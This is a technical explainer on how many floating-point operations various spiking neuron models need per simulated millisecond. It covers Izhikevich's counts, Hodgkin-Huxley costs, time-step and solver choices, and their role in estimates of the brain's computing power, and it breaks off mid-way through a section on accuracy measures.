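# The computational cost of spiking neuron models, from integrate-and-fire to Hodgkin-Huxley and multicompartment models

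## Neuron models and their place in a brain estimate

A spiking neuron model is a set of equations that predicts when a nerve cell will fire. The simplest models need a few arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, while the most detailed divide the cell's branching shape into many small pieces and need far more. Neuroscientists use spiking models mostly to study cells and circuits, but the models also appear in estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain, since any such estimate has to include the computation done by each neuron. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, works through such an estimate term by term.

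### What a neuron does

A typical neuron has a cell body, branches (dendrites) that receive signals, and one long fibre (the axon) that carries signals away. The axon splits at its far end, and each tip meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction with a thin gap.

Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions different on the two sides, which produces a voltage across the membrane called the membrane potential. The membrane contains ion channels, proteins that let particular ions through when they open. Some channels respond to the voltage. When the membrane potential rises to a threshold, these channels open, ions rush in, and the voltage rises sharply and falls back in a brief pulse called a spike.

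The spike runs down the axon to the synapses, where it can trigger the release of chemicals (neurotransmitters) that cross the gap and open channels in the receiving cell. This slightly raises the receiving cell's membrane potential if the synapse is excitatory, or lowers it if the synapse is inhibitory. Modellers usually represent the expected size of this change with one number, the synaptic weight. A neuron receives input from thousands of synapses, and whether it fires depends on how the resulting changes combine.

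### Simulating a neuron in time steps

A real membrane potential changes continuously. A computer can only jump from one moment to the next, so a simulation stores the voltage (and whatever other variables the model has) and advances it in small time steps, often between 0.01 and 1 millisecond long. The simplest way to do this is the forward Euler method:

new value = old value + time step × rate of change

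At each step the program adds the input that has just arrived, evaluates the model's equations to get the rate of change, updates the stored values and checks for a spike. It does this 1,000 times per simulated second with 1 ms steps and 100,000 times with 0.01 ms steps. In the plain version of this scheme, a silent neuron needs the same amount of computation as one that fires often, which matters a good deal for an estimate of the whole brain's computation.

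Four models, or families of models, cover most of what people put into the middle of that loop.

The leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) model has one variable, the voltage, which input raises or lowers and which otherwise leaks back towards its resting value. When the voltage reaches a fixed threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. The model has no ion channels and does not simulate the shape of the spike.

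The Izhikevich model, which Eugene Izhikevich published in 2003, adds a second variable and a squared voltage term to simple integrate-and-fire models. It still resets after each spike, but it can reproduce behaviour that they miss, such as firing quickly at the start of a stimulus and then slowing down.

The Hodgkin-Huxley (HH) model computes the flow of ions through voltage-dependent channels. Its equations produce both the rise and fall of the spike, so it needs no reset rule.

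All three are point models, which ignore the cell's shape and give it a single voltage. A multicompartment model divides the cell's branches into many connected pieces, each with its own voltage, so it can represent events in only part of the cell, including the spikes that some dendrites generate on their own.

Models that represent more of a neuron's biology require more arithmetic. Point models alone range from about five to about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, according to figures Carlsmith took from Izhikevich.

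### The unit of cost

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores as digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. FLOPs come in different precisions, which matters when comparing a brain estimate with a chip's advertised speed. A standard FLOP uses 32 bits. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough for the effect of a spike at a synapse. The estimates he collected for the information that a synapse stores range from a quarter of a bit to at least 4.7 bits, and one estimate for the membrane potential is 6 to 7 bits.

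A computer also needs enough memory and fast enough links between its processors, which FLOP/s do not measure. Izhikevich reported that he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights in his brain-scale simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) identifies memory capacity and the speed of links between processors as now the main hardware limits on simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate, so a figure in FLOP/s is not enough to determine whether a particular machine could do the job.

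### The formula

Carlsmith's main approach, the "mechanistic method", adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's own mechanisms:

total FLOP/s = synapse term + neuron term + learning + other signalling

The synapse term pays for the effect of each spike that arrives at a synapse. The neuron term pays for what Carlsmith calls firing decisions, the step from all those inputs to a spike or no spike, and it is here that the choice of neuron model enters. Written out, the two are:

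synapse term = number of synapses × average spikes per second at each × FLOPs per spike

neuron term = number of neurons × time steps per second × FLOPs per step

Learning covers how experience changes the brain, mainly by strengthening and weakening synapses. Nobody knows what algorithm the brain uses for this. Several experts Carlsmith consulted favoured an estimate of roughly twice the computation of a network that does not learn, by analogy with the standard training method for artificial neural networks. The last term covers other processes, such as chemicals that act on whole groups of neurons, direct electrical junctions between cells, and signals from the brain's non-neuronal cells. Carlsmith judges that these may matter to what the brain does but would add little arithmetic by comparison.

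Some ways of estimating the brain's computing power need no neuron model. One can scale up from an artificial system that does part of the brain's work, such as the retina's, or argue from the brain's energy supply. But any estimate built on the formula includes a neuron model, even if the author counts its computation as zero.

### How many neurons

The human brain is usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons, which estimators often round to 100 billion, written 1e11 in this literature. According to *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024), published estimates once ranged from 3 billion to a trillion, then settled at 100 billion around 1991 without any clear study behind the number. The 86 billion figure comes from a 2009 count by a group that used a chemical marker to tell neurons from other cells.

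That count covered four brains, all from men. Goriely, a mathematician, reworked the statistics and found that, with so few brains and so much variation among them, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion neurons. A second group later applied the same technique to five brains from women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion, for which Goriely calculated an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, but weight did not predict the number of neurons within that sample, and Goriely found no convincing explanation for the difference between the two averages. He concluded that we don't know how many neurons the human brain has.

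Roberto Lent, whose group made the lower count, replied in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). He defends the figure against the complaint about sample size and stresses how hard it is to work with post-mortem human brains, but still recommends using the number cautiously.

The dispute over the number of neurons hardly matters for a computing estimate. Counts range from 61 to 100 billion, a factor of 1.6, while the choice between two point models can change the estimate by a factor of more than 200. Rounding 86 billion up to 100 billion adds 16%.

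### How many synapses, and how busy

Synapses are harder to count. Most estimates give the average neuron between 1,000 and 10,000 of them, which puts the total between 1e14 and 1e15 (100 trillion to a quadrillion). The lower end looks a little too low. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) used a density of 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre of human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and a cortical volume of 475,000 cubic millimetres. That gives 3.3e14 synapses in the cortex alone. The more recent *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* used 660 million per cubic millimetre, which gives nearly the same total. So the "roughly 100 trillion" repeated in Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) is probably too low by a factor of three or more.

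The cortex is not typical of the brain, though. It holds about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 19%, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Lennie's figures give 17,500 synapses per cortical neuron. If all the brain's synapses were in the cortex, the whole-brain average would be about 3,900 per neuron.

A synapse receives a spike each time the sending neuron fires, so the estimate still needs the average firing rate. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older brain estimates used averages of that order. Recordings in living brains mostly show between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, and even these may overstate the average, because electrodes find active cells more easily than quiet ones. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90% of neurons in the primary visual cortex of cats are nearly silent.

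Lennie avoided the sampling problem by estimating the average firing rate from the cortex's energy use. He converted the rate at which the cortex burns glucose into molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells run on, and got 3.4e21 a minute. About half, 1.7e21, powers the pumps that keep ions on their proper sides of the membrane. Holding the cells at their resting voltage takes 1.3e21 of that, which leaves 3.9e20 a minute for restoring the ion balance after spikes. The pumps use about 2.2e9 molecules per spike, which gives an average of 0.16 spikes per second for each of the 19 billion cortical neurons.

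Lennie's estimate of the average firing rate comes from subtracting one large number from another, so a modest error in either would shift it noticeably. When he set a group of assumptions to values that lower the energy used per spike or raise the energy available, the rate rose only to 0.94 spikes per second. With his best estimates, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would make the cortex use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

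Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 spike per second, based more on this argument than on the recordings. The choice is defensible, but the experts he spoke to tended to use 1 to 10. His range also applies a result about the cortex to the whole brain, though four fifths of neurons lie outside the cortex.

### Why the neuron term is not negligible

Neurons can add significantly to an estimate of the brain's compute, even though each has thousands of synapses, because synapse compute is counted per spike while neuron models are updated at every time step, including between spikes. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, nevertheless thought the compute for firing decisions would be "in the noise" next to the compute for synapses.

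A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving a spike once every ten seconds, receives 1,000 spikes a second. In the simplest treatment, each spike requires one FLOP to add a synaptic weight to the membrane potential, so the synapses require 1,000 FLOP/s. Updating the neuron once a millisecond also means 1,000 events a second, but each update takes more than one operation. The simplest integrate-and-fire model takes about 5 FLOPs per update, or 5,000 FLOP/s, while a Hodgkin-Huxley model requires about 1.2 million FLOP/s. The neuron term is therefore five times as large as the synapse term with the integrate-and-fire model and over a thousand times as large with the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

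Across the whole brain, too, the number of neuron updates is comparable to the number of spikes arriving at synapses. Between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second, give 1e13 to 1e15 arrivals per second. Updating 1e11 neurons 1,000 times per second gives 1e14 updates per second, in the middle of that range, before counting the operations each update takes.

The synapse term can match the neuron term if each spike arrival takes more computation. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike, partly because the channels that a spike opens take time to close, and a careful model might have to track this. Higher firing rates would also increase the synapses' share of the total, since they raise the synapse term but not a clock-driven neuron term.

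All of this assumes that the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives but updates a neuron at every step. Some simulators work this way, and Carlsmith adopts the convention, but a program could treat either one differently. If it also updated every synapse at every millisecond, there would be 1e17 to 1e18 synapse updates a second, and synapses would again account for most of the computation because there are so many of them. Neurons could also be updated less often. Paul Christiano, who advised on the investigation, suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over many steps and then computing the whole pattern of output spikes at once. Another estimate, by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, appears to count the neuron model's computation only when the neuron fires. For a cell that fires once a second or less, this cuts the neuron term by a factor of a thousand or more. So when checking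 someone's total, it helps to find out how they counted events before arguing about which neuron model they used.

### Enough for the task, or faithful to the biology

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the human brain can. He compares this to judging whether you have enough bricks for a bridge when you can only study an old one. If the old bridge is brick, counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a cleverer design might use fewer. If it is steel, there is no clear "equivalent" number of bricks until you say what the new bridge is for.

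By this standard, simple neuron models may be enough, because what happens inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only through the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can leave out or summarise everything else in the cell, however complex.

A model meant to copy the biology has different requirements from one meant only to perform tasks. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an "emulation" if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, and a "simulation" if it only matches the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing. An estimate for emulation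 may have to include ion channels or dendrites that an estimate for task performance could leave out. The definition does not determine which neuron model to use, though, because it requires the same causes "at a chosen level of biophysical detail" and leaves that level open.

Carlsmith noticed that some experts start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for a strong reason to add detail, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want proof before they remove any. The evidence is thin enough that the starting point can decide the answer, and the answers differ by orders of magnitude. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is still unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They think experiments have to settle this, beginning with worms, fruit flies and larval zebrafish, whose nervous systems are small enough to map in full.

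## Counting the operations in one millisecond of each point model

Most of the commonly cited operation counts for neuron models, including the 5 and 1,200 operations that Carlsmith used, come from Izhikevich (2004), *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* Izhikevich compared eleven models by how many floating-point operations each needs to simulate 1 ms and how many kinds of real firing behaviour each can reproduce. He gave only a total for most of the models, but readers can recount the operations by hand from the equations.

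### The counting rules

Izhikevich advances every model by forward Euler with a fixed time step. He counts each arithmetic operation as one, and also each comparison, such as checking whether the voltage has reached the threshold. An exponential counts as ten. The count excludes the work of adding up the input current, written I in the equations below, because another part of the program does it. The count also excludes the reset after a spike, which makes little difference because the reset takes only an operation or two per spike.

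Izhikevich's loosest rule was for the time step. For each model he chose a step that gave "a reasonable numerical accuracy", without setting a common error limit.

Izhikevich labels the column "FLOPS" but means operations per simulated millisecond, so a reader who wants FLOP/s has to multiply by 1,000. *Josephson junction simulation of neurons* (2010) mistakenly lists the same 5, 13 and 1,200 as operations per spike, which would be right only for a neuron that fired a thousand times a second. For one that fires once a second, the simplest model takes about 5,000 operations per spike. The mistake may come from the idea that a spike lasts about a millisecond, which *Phase diagrams and dynamics of a computationally efficient map-based neuron model* mentions when explaining Izhikevich's measure.

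### Leaky integrate-and-fire and its relatives

The LIF model has one equation. In the form that Parepko, Shulepin and Nasybullin (2026), in *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models*, use in their survey of point models, it reads:

dV/dt = I − g(V − V0)

if V ≥ Vth, then V becomes Vreset

V is the membrane potential, V0 its resting value and g the strength of the leak. With a step of 1 ms, forward Euler turns the equation into:

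new V = V + I − g(V − V0)

The program subtracts V0 from V, multiplies the difference by g, subtracts the product from I and adds the result to V. These four operations and the comparison with the threshold make five, which is Izhikevich's figure.

If we measure all voltages from the resting value, V0 disappears and the step becomes (1 − g) × V + I. The program can compute 1 − g once and store it, so each step needs one multiplication, one addition and the comparison. This reduces the count from five operations to three, a difference too small to matter when estimating the computation of a whole brain.

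The way a model handles input can affect the count more. The plain LIF model leaves out the slow closing of the channels that an arriving spike opens. A more careful version tracks it with two extra variables, one for excitatory and one for inhibitory input, which both decay at every step. Smith's *Efficient Digital Neurons for Large Scale Cortical Architectures* gives equations for such a model in a form suited to hardware. By Izhikevich's rules, they take about ten operations per step: two for the decays, seven for the voltage and one for the comparison. Smith also designed circuits for both kinds of neuron and converted all their operations into equivalent additions. The version with decaying inputs needed up to ten times as many as the plain one, though a simplified design he proposed needed only about twice as many.

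These decays happen at every step, whether or not a spike arrives, so they belong in the neuron term. An estimate of 5 operations for the neuron term and one operation per spike for the synapse term omits them.

Two relatives of the LIF model cost only slightly more. The quadratic integrate-and-fire model replaces the straight-line leak with a product:

dV/dt = I + a(V − V0)(V − Vth)

Above the threshold, the product grows quickly and V rises sharply, much as at the start of a real spike, until the program resets it at a chosen peak. Each step takes two subtractions, two multiplications, two additions and a comparison, for a total of seven operations.

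The adaptive model keeps the linear equation and adds a second variable for a slow potassium current. Each spike increases this current, which holds the voltage down as it fades, so the cell fires less and less often under a steady input. Including the current in the voltage equation takes three operations and updating its decay takes two, which raises the total from the LIF model's five operations to ten.

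Izhikevich also gives 10 operations for a resonate-and-fire model, whose voltage can oscillate below the threshold, and 9 to 13 for an integrate-and-fire-or-burst model, which adds a calcium current. Parepko and colleagues list 26 for the integrate-and-fire-or-burst model and do not explain the difference.

### The Izhikevich model

The model that now carries Izhikevich's name came a year before the comparison. Izhikevich (2003), in *Simple Model of Spiking Neurons*, aimed for firing patterns as rich as those of the Hodgkin-Huxley family at close to the cost of integrate-and-fire. Written out, it reads:

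dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

if v ≥ 30 mV, then v becomes c and u becomes u + d

The variable v is the membrane potential in millivolts, and u represents the combined effect of the potassium and sodium channels that pull the voltage back down after it rises. The parameter a sets how quickly u reacts, b sets how strongly u follows the voltage, and c and d determine how v and u change after a spike. Changing these four parameters gives different types of cell. The 30 mV is the peak of the spike, not its threshold, which lies between −70 and −50 mV and shifts with the cell's recent activity.

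Izhikevich gives the cost as 13 operations per millisecond. One forward Euler step of 1 ms, written in the plainest way, matches it:

| Part of the step | What the program does | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04v² | multiply v by v, then by 0.04 | 2 |
| 5v | multiply | 1 |
| 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I | four additions or subtractions | 4 |
| new v | add the old v | 1 |
| a(bv − u) | multiply by b, subtract u, multiply by a | 3 |
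| new u | add the old u | 1 |
| spike or no spike | compare v with 30 | 1 |
| Total | | 13 |

Simplifying the algebra saves a little here too. In *Classification of Bursting Mappings*, Izhikevich and Hoppensteadt (2004) merge the old value of v into the 5v term to get 6v, and for one choice of a and b they reduce the second equation to 0.004v + 0.98u. That version takes 11 operations.

The program Izhikevich published in 2003 advances v in two half-millisecond steps per millisecond, then updates u once. notebook.community's *Izhikevich's pulse-coupled network* reproduces the MATLAB code, which simulates 1,000 connected neurons. A comment in the code gives numerical stability as the reason for the half-steps. Each half-step takes the eight operations for v plus a multiplication by 0.5, so the two together take 18. With four operations for u and one comparison, the program takes 23 operations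 per neuron per millisecond, compared with 13 in the 2004 article. Since u and I stay the same in both half-steps, a programmer could combine them just once and cut the total to about 15.

So one 1 ms step does cost 13 operations, but the author's own code did not update the voltage in a single 1 ms step. *A Brief History of Excitable Map-Based Neurons and Neural Networks* (2013) treats one step as 1 ms but notes that some authors use 0.5 ms, which roughly doubles the cost per millisecond if both variables take the shorter step. According to the documentation of *izhikevich* in the simulator NEST, the 2003 scheme departs from ordinary forward Euler in two ways: it updates v in half-steps, and it uses the new v instead of the old one to update u. NEST still offers the published scheme for replicating old results, but it now uses standard Euler by default.

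For a brain estimate, all of these versions take about 10 to 30 operations per millisecond if the time step is at least 0.5 ms. With 0.1 ms steps, the same arithmetic comes to about 140.

### The Hodgkin-Huxley model

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their model in 1952 to explain the spike in the giant axon of the squid. It has four equations. The first adds up the currents that cross the membrane:

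C dV/dt = I − gK n⁴(V − VK) − gNa m³h(V − VNa) − gL(V − VL)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three terms after I are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small constant leak. Each g is the maximum conductance of a set of channels, and VK, VNa and VL are the voltages at which the corresponding currents stop.

The other three variables, n, m and h, lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels are open. One can picture a potassium channel as having four gates, each open with probability n, so that all four are open with probability n⁴. A sodium channel has three gates of type m and one of type h. When the voltage rises, the m gates open quickly and let in the sodium that starts the spike. The h gates then close and the n gates open, both more slowly, and the voltage falls again. All three variables follow the same kind of equation:

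dn/dt = αn(1 − n) − βn n

with m and h in place of n for the other two. Here α is the rate at which closed gates open and β the rate at which open gates close. Both depend on the voltage, through formulas that Hodgkin and Huxley fitted to their measurements. With V measured from the resting potential, the formulas are:

| Gate | Opening rate α | Closing rate β |
|---|---|---|
| n | 0.01(10 − V) / (e^((10 − V)/10) − 1) | 0.125 e^(−V/80) |
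| m | 0.1(25 − V) / (e^((25 − V)/10) − 1) | 4 e^(−V/18) |
| h | 0.07 e^(−V/20) | 1 / (e^((30 − V)/10) + 1) |

Each of the six formulas contains one exponential, and the voltage keeps changing, so a plain program has to evaluate all six at every step.

Izhikevich puts the cost at 120 operations for a step of 0.1 ms, hence 1,200 per millisecond, and calls the model "extremely expensive to implement". He does not break the 120 down, but one can get exactly that number by writing out the step as it stands, without saving any repeated piece for reuse:

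| Part of the step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Six exponentials, at 10 each | 60 |
| The rest of the arithmetic in the six rates | 22 |
| Updating n, m and h, at 6 each | 18 |
| Updating the voltage | 19 |
| Checking for a spike | 1 |
| Total | 120 |

He may have counted a little differently and rounded. Reusing repeated pieces saves only about seven operations, so the exact bookkeeping hardly matters. The price of an exponential matters a great deal, because at ten operations each the exponentials already make up half of the total. A computer works out an exponential as a series of simpler operations, and how many it needs depends on the processor, the software library and the precision. Izhikevich himself says "only ten", which suggests that he thought the figure low. Keeping the other 60 operations fixed and changing the price gives:

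| Operations per exponential | Operations per 0.1 ms step | Operations per ms | Multiple of the Izhikevich model's 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 660 | 51 |
| 10 | 120 | 1,200 | 92 |
| 20 | 180 | 1,800 | 138 |
| 40 | 300 | 3,000 | 231 |

The first row is included because Parepko and colleagues state that they count every primary operation, including exponentiation, as one. However, their comparison table gives 1,200 operations for Hodgkin-Huxley, which is Izhikevich's figure and assumes ten operations per exponential. Under their own rule, the count should be about 660. Their recent survey therefore does not provide an independent count for this model.

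Many programs avoid computing the exponentials during the simulation. The rates depend only on the voltage, so a program can compute them once for a range of voltages, store them in a table, and then interpolate between the two nearest entries. According to *Software for Brain Network Simulations*, a table with an entry every 0.1 mV makes the Hodgkin-Huxley calculation at least ten times faster, with an error below 0.3%. Entries every 1 mV keep the error below 5%. In *Beyond LIF Neurons on Neuromorphic Hardware*, 12 kB of tables remove nine exponentials and twelve divisions from the channel updates. Six of those exponentials are for the rates, and the solver evidently uses the other three to advance the three gates.

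By Izhikevich's operation counts, a step with tables would take about 50 operations, or 500 per millisecond, a little under half of the 1,200 needed without them. If the tenfold gain applies to the whole step, a real exponential must have taken as long as 70 operations or more. If it applies only to the rate formulas, it is compatible with Izhikevich's counts. In either case, tables replace arithmetic with memory reads, which a FLOP/s figure does not include. Tables also explain part of the wide range that Zanichelli and colleagues give for this model, from a few hundred operations per millisecond to well over a thousand.

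### Cost per update and updates per millisecond

Izhikevich's figures multiply two separate things, the arithmetic in one update and the number of updates in a millisecond. Splitting them apart changes how the list looks:

| Model | Operations per update | Time step (ms) | Updates per ms | Operations per ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
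| Integrate-and-fire with adaptation | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| FitzHugh-Nagumo | 18 | 0.25 | 4 | 72 |
| Hindmarsh-Rose | 30 | 0.25 | 4 | 120 |
| Wilson | 45 | 0.25 | 4 | 180 |
| Morris-Lecar | 60 | 0.1 | 10 | 600 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,200 |

The Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 240 times as many operations per simulated millisecond as the LIF model. Each update takes 24 times as many operations, and the shorter time step requires 10 times as many updates.

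The FitzHugh-Nagumo model shows the effect more clearly. It is a two-variable simplification of Hodgkin-Huxley, and one update takes 18 operations, only five more than the Izhikevich model. Simulating a millisecond, however, takes more than five times as many operations, because FitzHugh-Nagumo has no reset. A model with a reset can jump from the top of the spike straight to the voltage afterwards, but FitzHugh-Nagumo has to trace the spike's rise and fall, which last about a millisecond. Izhikevich therefore uses a step of 0.25 ms for it. The same reasoning applies to every model below it in the table.

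The step sizes are partly a matter of judgement. The suggested step for the Wilson model, a set of four polynomial equations for cortical cells, was 0.1 ms, but Izhikevich found that he could lengthen it to 0.25 ms without much loss of precision. At 0.1 ms the model would take 450 operations per millisecond instead of 180. For Morris-Lecar, a two-variable model of a barnacle's muscle fibre, he reports that 0.1 ms was the largest step that gave reasonable results. That model also contains hyperbolic tangents and exponentials, so its count of 600, like the Hodgkin-Huxley figure, depends on how many operations those functions take. The count of 120 for Hindmarsh-Rose, a model of a cell in the thalamus, is a best case by Izhikevich's account. It assumes that someone has already found suitable formulas for three functions that the model leaves open, and that the formulas are simple polynomials.

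Published figures are easier to interpret once the operations per step are separated from the number of steps per millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for the LIF model, and the upper end matches four arithmetic operations per step with steps of 0.1 ms. Their range for the Izhikevich model starts at 10 to 40 and rises to hundreds or thousands for higher accuracy or shorter steps. *IO Pad Integrity in Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Chips* (2026) integrates Hodgkin-Huxley by Euler's method with a step of 0.01, presumably in milliseconds, the usual unit for this model. At 120 operations per step, that would be 12,000 per millisecond, ten times the standard figure for the same model.

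A comparison is fair only if the time steps give the models similar accuracy. Skocik and Long chose the steps this way in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models* and concluded that the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models need about the same amount of computation, which contradicts the factor of 92.

### The twenty firing behaviours

Izhikevich compared the models on both their cost and their ability to reproduce 20 behaviors that real neurons show when an experimenter injects simple pulses of current.

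Six of them describe the pattern of spikes during a steady input. Some cells fire for as long as the input lasts (tonic spiking), and others fire once at the start (phasic spiking). Some fire bursts of rapid spikes, either repeatedly or only at the start, and some begin with a burst and continue with single spikes. The most common excitatory cell in the cortex fires more slowly as the input continues (spike frequency adaptation).

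Five more concern how strong or how sudden an input has to be. Class 1 cells can fire at any rate from about 2 to 200 spikes per second, depending on the strength of the input, while class 2 cells are either silent or fire at a fairly high rate, such as 40 per second. Most cortical cells respond to a weak input only after a delay of up to tens of milliseconds. Some do not fire in response to a slowly rising current but do fire in response to a smaller one that arrives abruptly (accommodation). The threshold can also change. In Izhikevich's example, a pulse that raises the voltage by 10 mV produces a spike only if a brief inhibitory input comes just before it.

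Another three involve rhythm. Some cells show small voltage oscillations below the threshold. These cells can be resonators, which respond best to pairs of spikes at a particular spacing, whereas integrators respond more strongly the closer together their inputs arrive. Four involve inhibition. When an inhibitory input ends, some cells fire a single rebound spike and others a rebound burst. Some cells in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, fire single spikes or bursts during the inhibition. The last two are bistability, where one pulse switches a cell from rest to steady firing and another switches it back, and a raised voltage after a spike, which makes the cell easier to excite for a while.

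Izhikevich tests whether a modeller can get each behaviour from a model by choosing its parameters. No single neuron shows every behaviour; for example, a cell cannot be an integrator and a resonator at once.

The LIF model reproduces three of these behaviors: it fires steadily, it is class 1 and it integrates. It fails on most of the others because its only variable is the voltage, which resets to the same value after each spike. The model therefore keeps no record of having just fired, so it cannot slow its firing or burst. The quadratic model adds delayed spikes, a movable threshold and bistability with two extra operations, but it still has only one variable and cannot burst or adapt. The adaptive model can slow its firing, but Izhikevich notes that it lacks many other important properties.

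The Izhikevich model can produce all 20, and the 2004 article shows a simulation of each. The Hodgkin-Huxley model can too, although its behaviour is quite limited with Hodgkin and Huxley's original parameter values. The Wilson model can produce all 20 with suitable parameters, which Izhikevich says are hard to find, and the Hindmarsh-Rose model can in principle. The FitzHugh-Nagumo model cannot burst without added noise, and the Morris-Lecar model needs a third equation to burst repeatedly.

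The list measures how closely a model can imitate recordings from single cells. It does not show whether the brain needs all these behaviours to function.

### Izhikevich's verdict

Izhikevich calls the LIF model "one of the worst models to use in simulations" and recommends it only to people who want to prove results mathematically, since its equation is linear. He prefers the quadratic model, which needs almost the same number of operations, for large networks of integrators. He recommends Hodgkin-Huxley for studying how a cell's behaviour depends on measurable physiological quantities, but warns that only tens of connected neurons would run in real time. He recommends his own model for simulating thousands of cortical neurons with realistic spike timing.

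Izhikevich's figure of tens of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons in real time is lower than his own operation count implies. At 1,200 operations per millisecond for each neuron, his 1 GHz desktop PC could update about 800 of them in real time if it performed one operation per clock tick. His MATLAB program ran 1,000 Izhikevich neurons in real time on that PC, and he reckoned that a C version would run up to twenty times faster. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes about 92 times as many operations as an Izhikevich neuron, so the MATLAB program could run about 11 of them. "Tens" therefore looks about right for that program but too low for the hardware.

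Izhikevich was ranking his own model, and his comparison favoured it in several ways. He chose the 20 behaviours, and he had already found parameters for his model that produce every one of them. He searched for the other models' parameters himself. Where he thought a model should be capable of a behaviour but did not find parameters for it "within a reasonable period of time", he left the square in his table empty, so an empty square may reflect the length of the search and not a limit of the model. He also counted his own model's operations at a 1 ms step, although his published program had used half-steps for the voltage. He was open about most of this, and his case against the LIF model does not depend on any of it, because a model with a single variable, a fixed threshold and a fixed reset cannot burst or adapt.

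The operation counts for the integrate-and-fire models and for one step of the Izhikevich model follow directly from the equations, and the count of 120 for a Hodgkin-Huxley step is right if an exponential counts as ten operations. The time steps are the weak point of the comparison, because Izhikevich used a step ten times as long for his own model as for Hodgkin-Huxley.

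## Choosing the time step and the solver

If a program updates a neuron at fixed time steps, halving the step doubles the number of operations. A Hodgkin-Huxley update of 120 operations comes to 1,200 operations per millisecond with the 0.1 ms step that Izhikevich used. Modellers who want more accuracy often use steps of 0.01 or 0.005 ms, according to *Predicting Spike Features of Hodgkin-Huxley-Type Neurons With Simple Artificial Neural Network*. Those steps bring the total to 12,000 or 24,000 operations per millisecond for the same equations. An operation count therefore means little unless the required accuracy is also stated.

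To measure accuracy, a modeller usually runs the model once with an extremely short step, treats the result as correct, and compares runs with longer steps against it. This tests how well the program solves the equations, not how well the equations describe a real neuron. The modeller also has to choose what to compare. Matching the firing rate is easier than matching the time of every spike, because a program can produce the right number of spikes even if they are all late.

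In a network, matching every spike may be impossible. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2009), in *Library-based numerical reduction of the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron for network simulation*, simulated networks of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, each connected to all the others. When the connections were weak or strong, shorter steps brought the simulation closer to a single solution. At intermediate strengths the network was chaotic, so tiny errors grew and the voltage traces did not converge however short the step. Only statistics, such as the average firing rate and the spread of the gaps between spikes, were reliable, and a simulation of a brain in such a state can't be expected to match more than these.

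### The models at equal accuracy

Skocik and Long gave the LIF, Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models a constant input that made each fire regularly. They tried five time steps and three solvers: forward Euler, fourth-order Runge-Kutta and exponential Euler. Runge-Kutta evaluates the rate of change four times per step and takes a weighted average, which for the Izhikevich model means about 65 operations per step instead of the 13 needed by forward Euler. Exponential Euler treats the equation as a simple decay towards a fixed value during each step and solves that exactly. For each model, they worked out which step gave accurate results and how many floating-point operations the model then needed. The LIF model needed the fewest, and the other two needed about the same number, which contradicts Izhikevich's ranking.

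Their Hodgkin-Huxley model read its channel rates from tables, which saves more than half of the arithmetic in each step. Their accuracy test was also fairly forgiving. They measured the voltage error over a single spike and a firing frequency calculated from the times of the second and last spikes, so errors in the spikes between could go unnoticed. Even so, Long's estimate had changed greatly since 2008, when he put the LIF model at about 10,000 times faster than Hodgkin-Huxley in *Scalable Biologically Inspired Neural Networks with Spike Time Based Learning*.

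Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2017) repeated the experiment with stricter measures in *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*. They used the same models and solvers, with time steps of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 ms and firing rates of about 70, 90 and 120 spikes per second. Each run covered 10, 100 or 1,000 ms, and they ran Hodgkin-Huxley with and without tables. They measured each model against its own Runge-Kutta solution at 0.0001 ms.

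They scored spike timing by counting the spikes that fell within 2 ms of a reference spike, with a correction for chance matches. For the voltage they calculated, at every moment,

1 / (1 + (difference in mV / 15)²)

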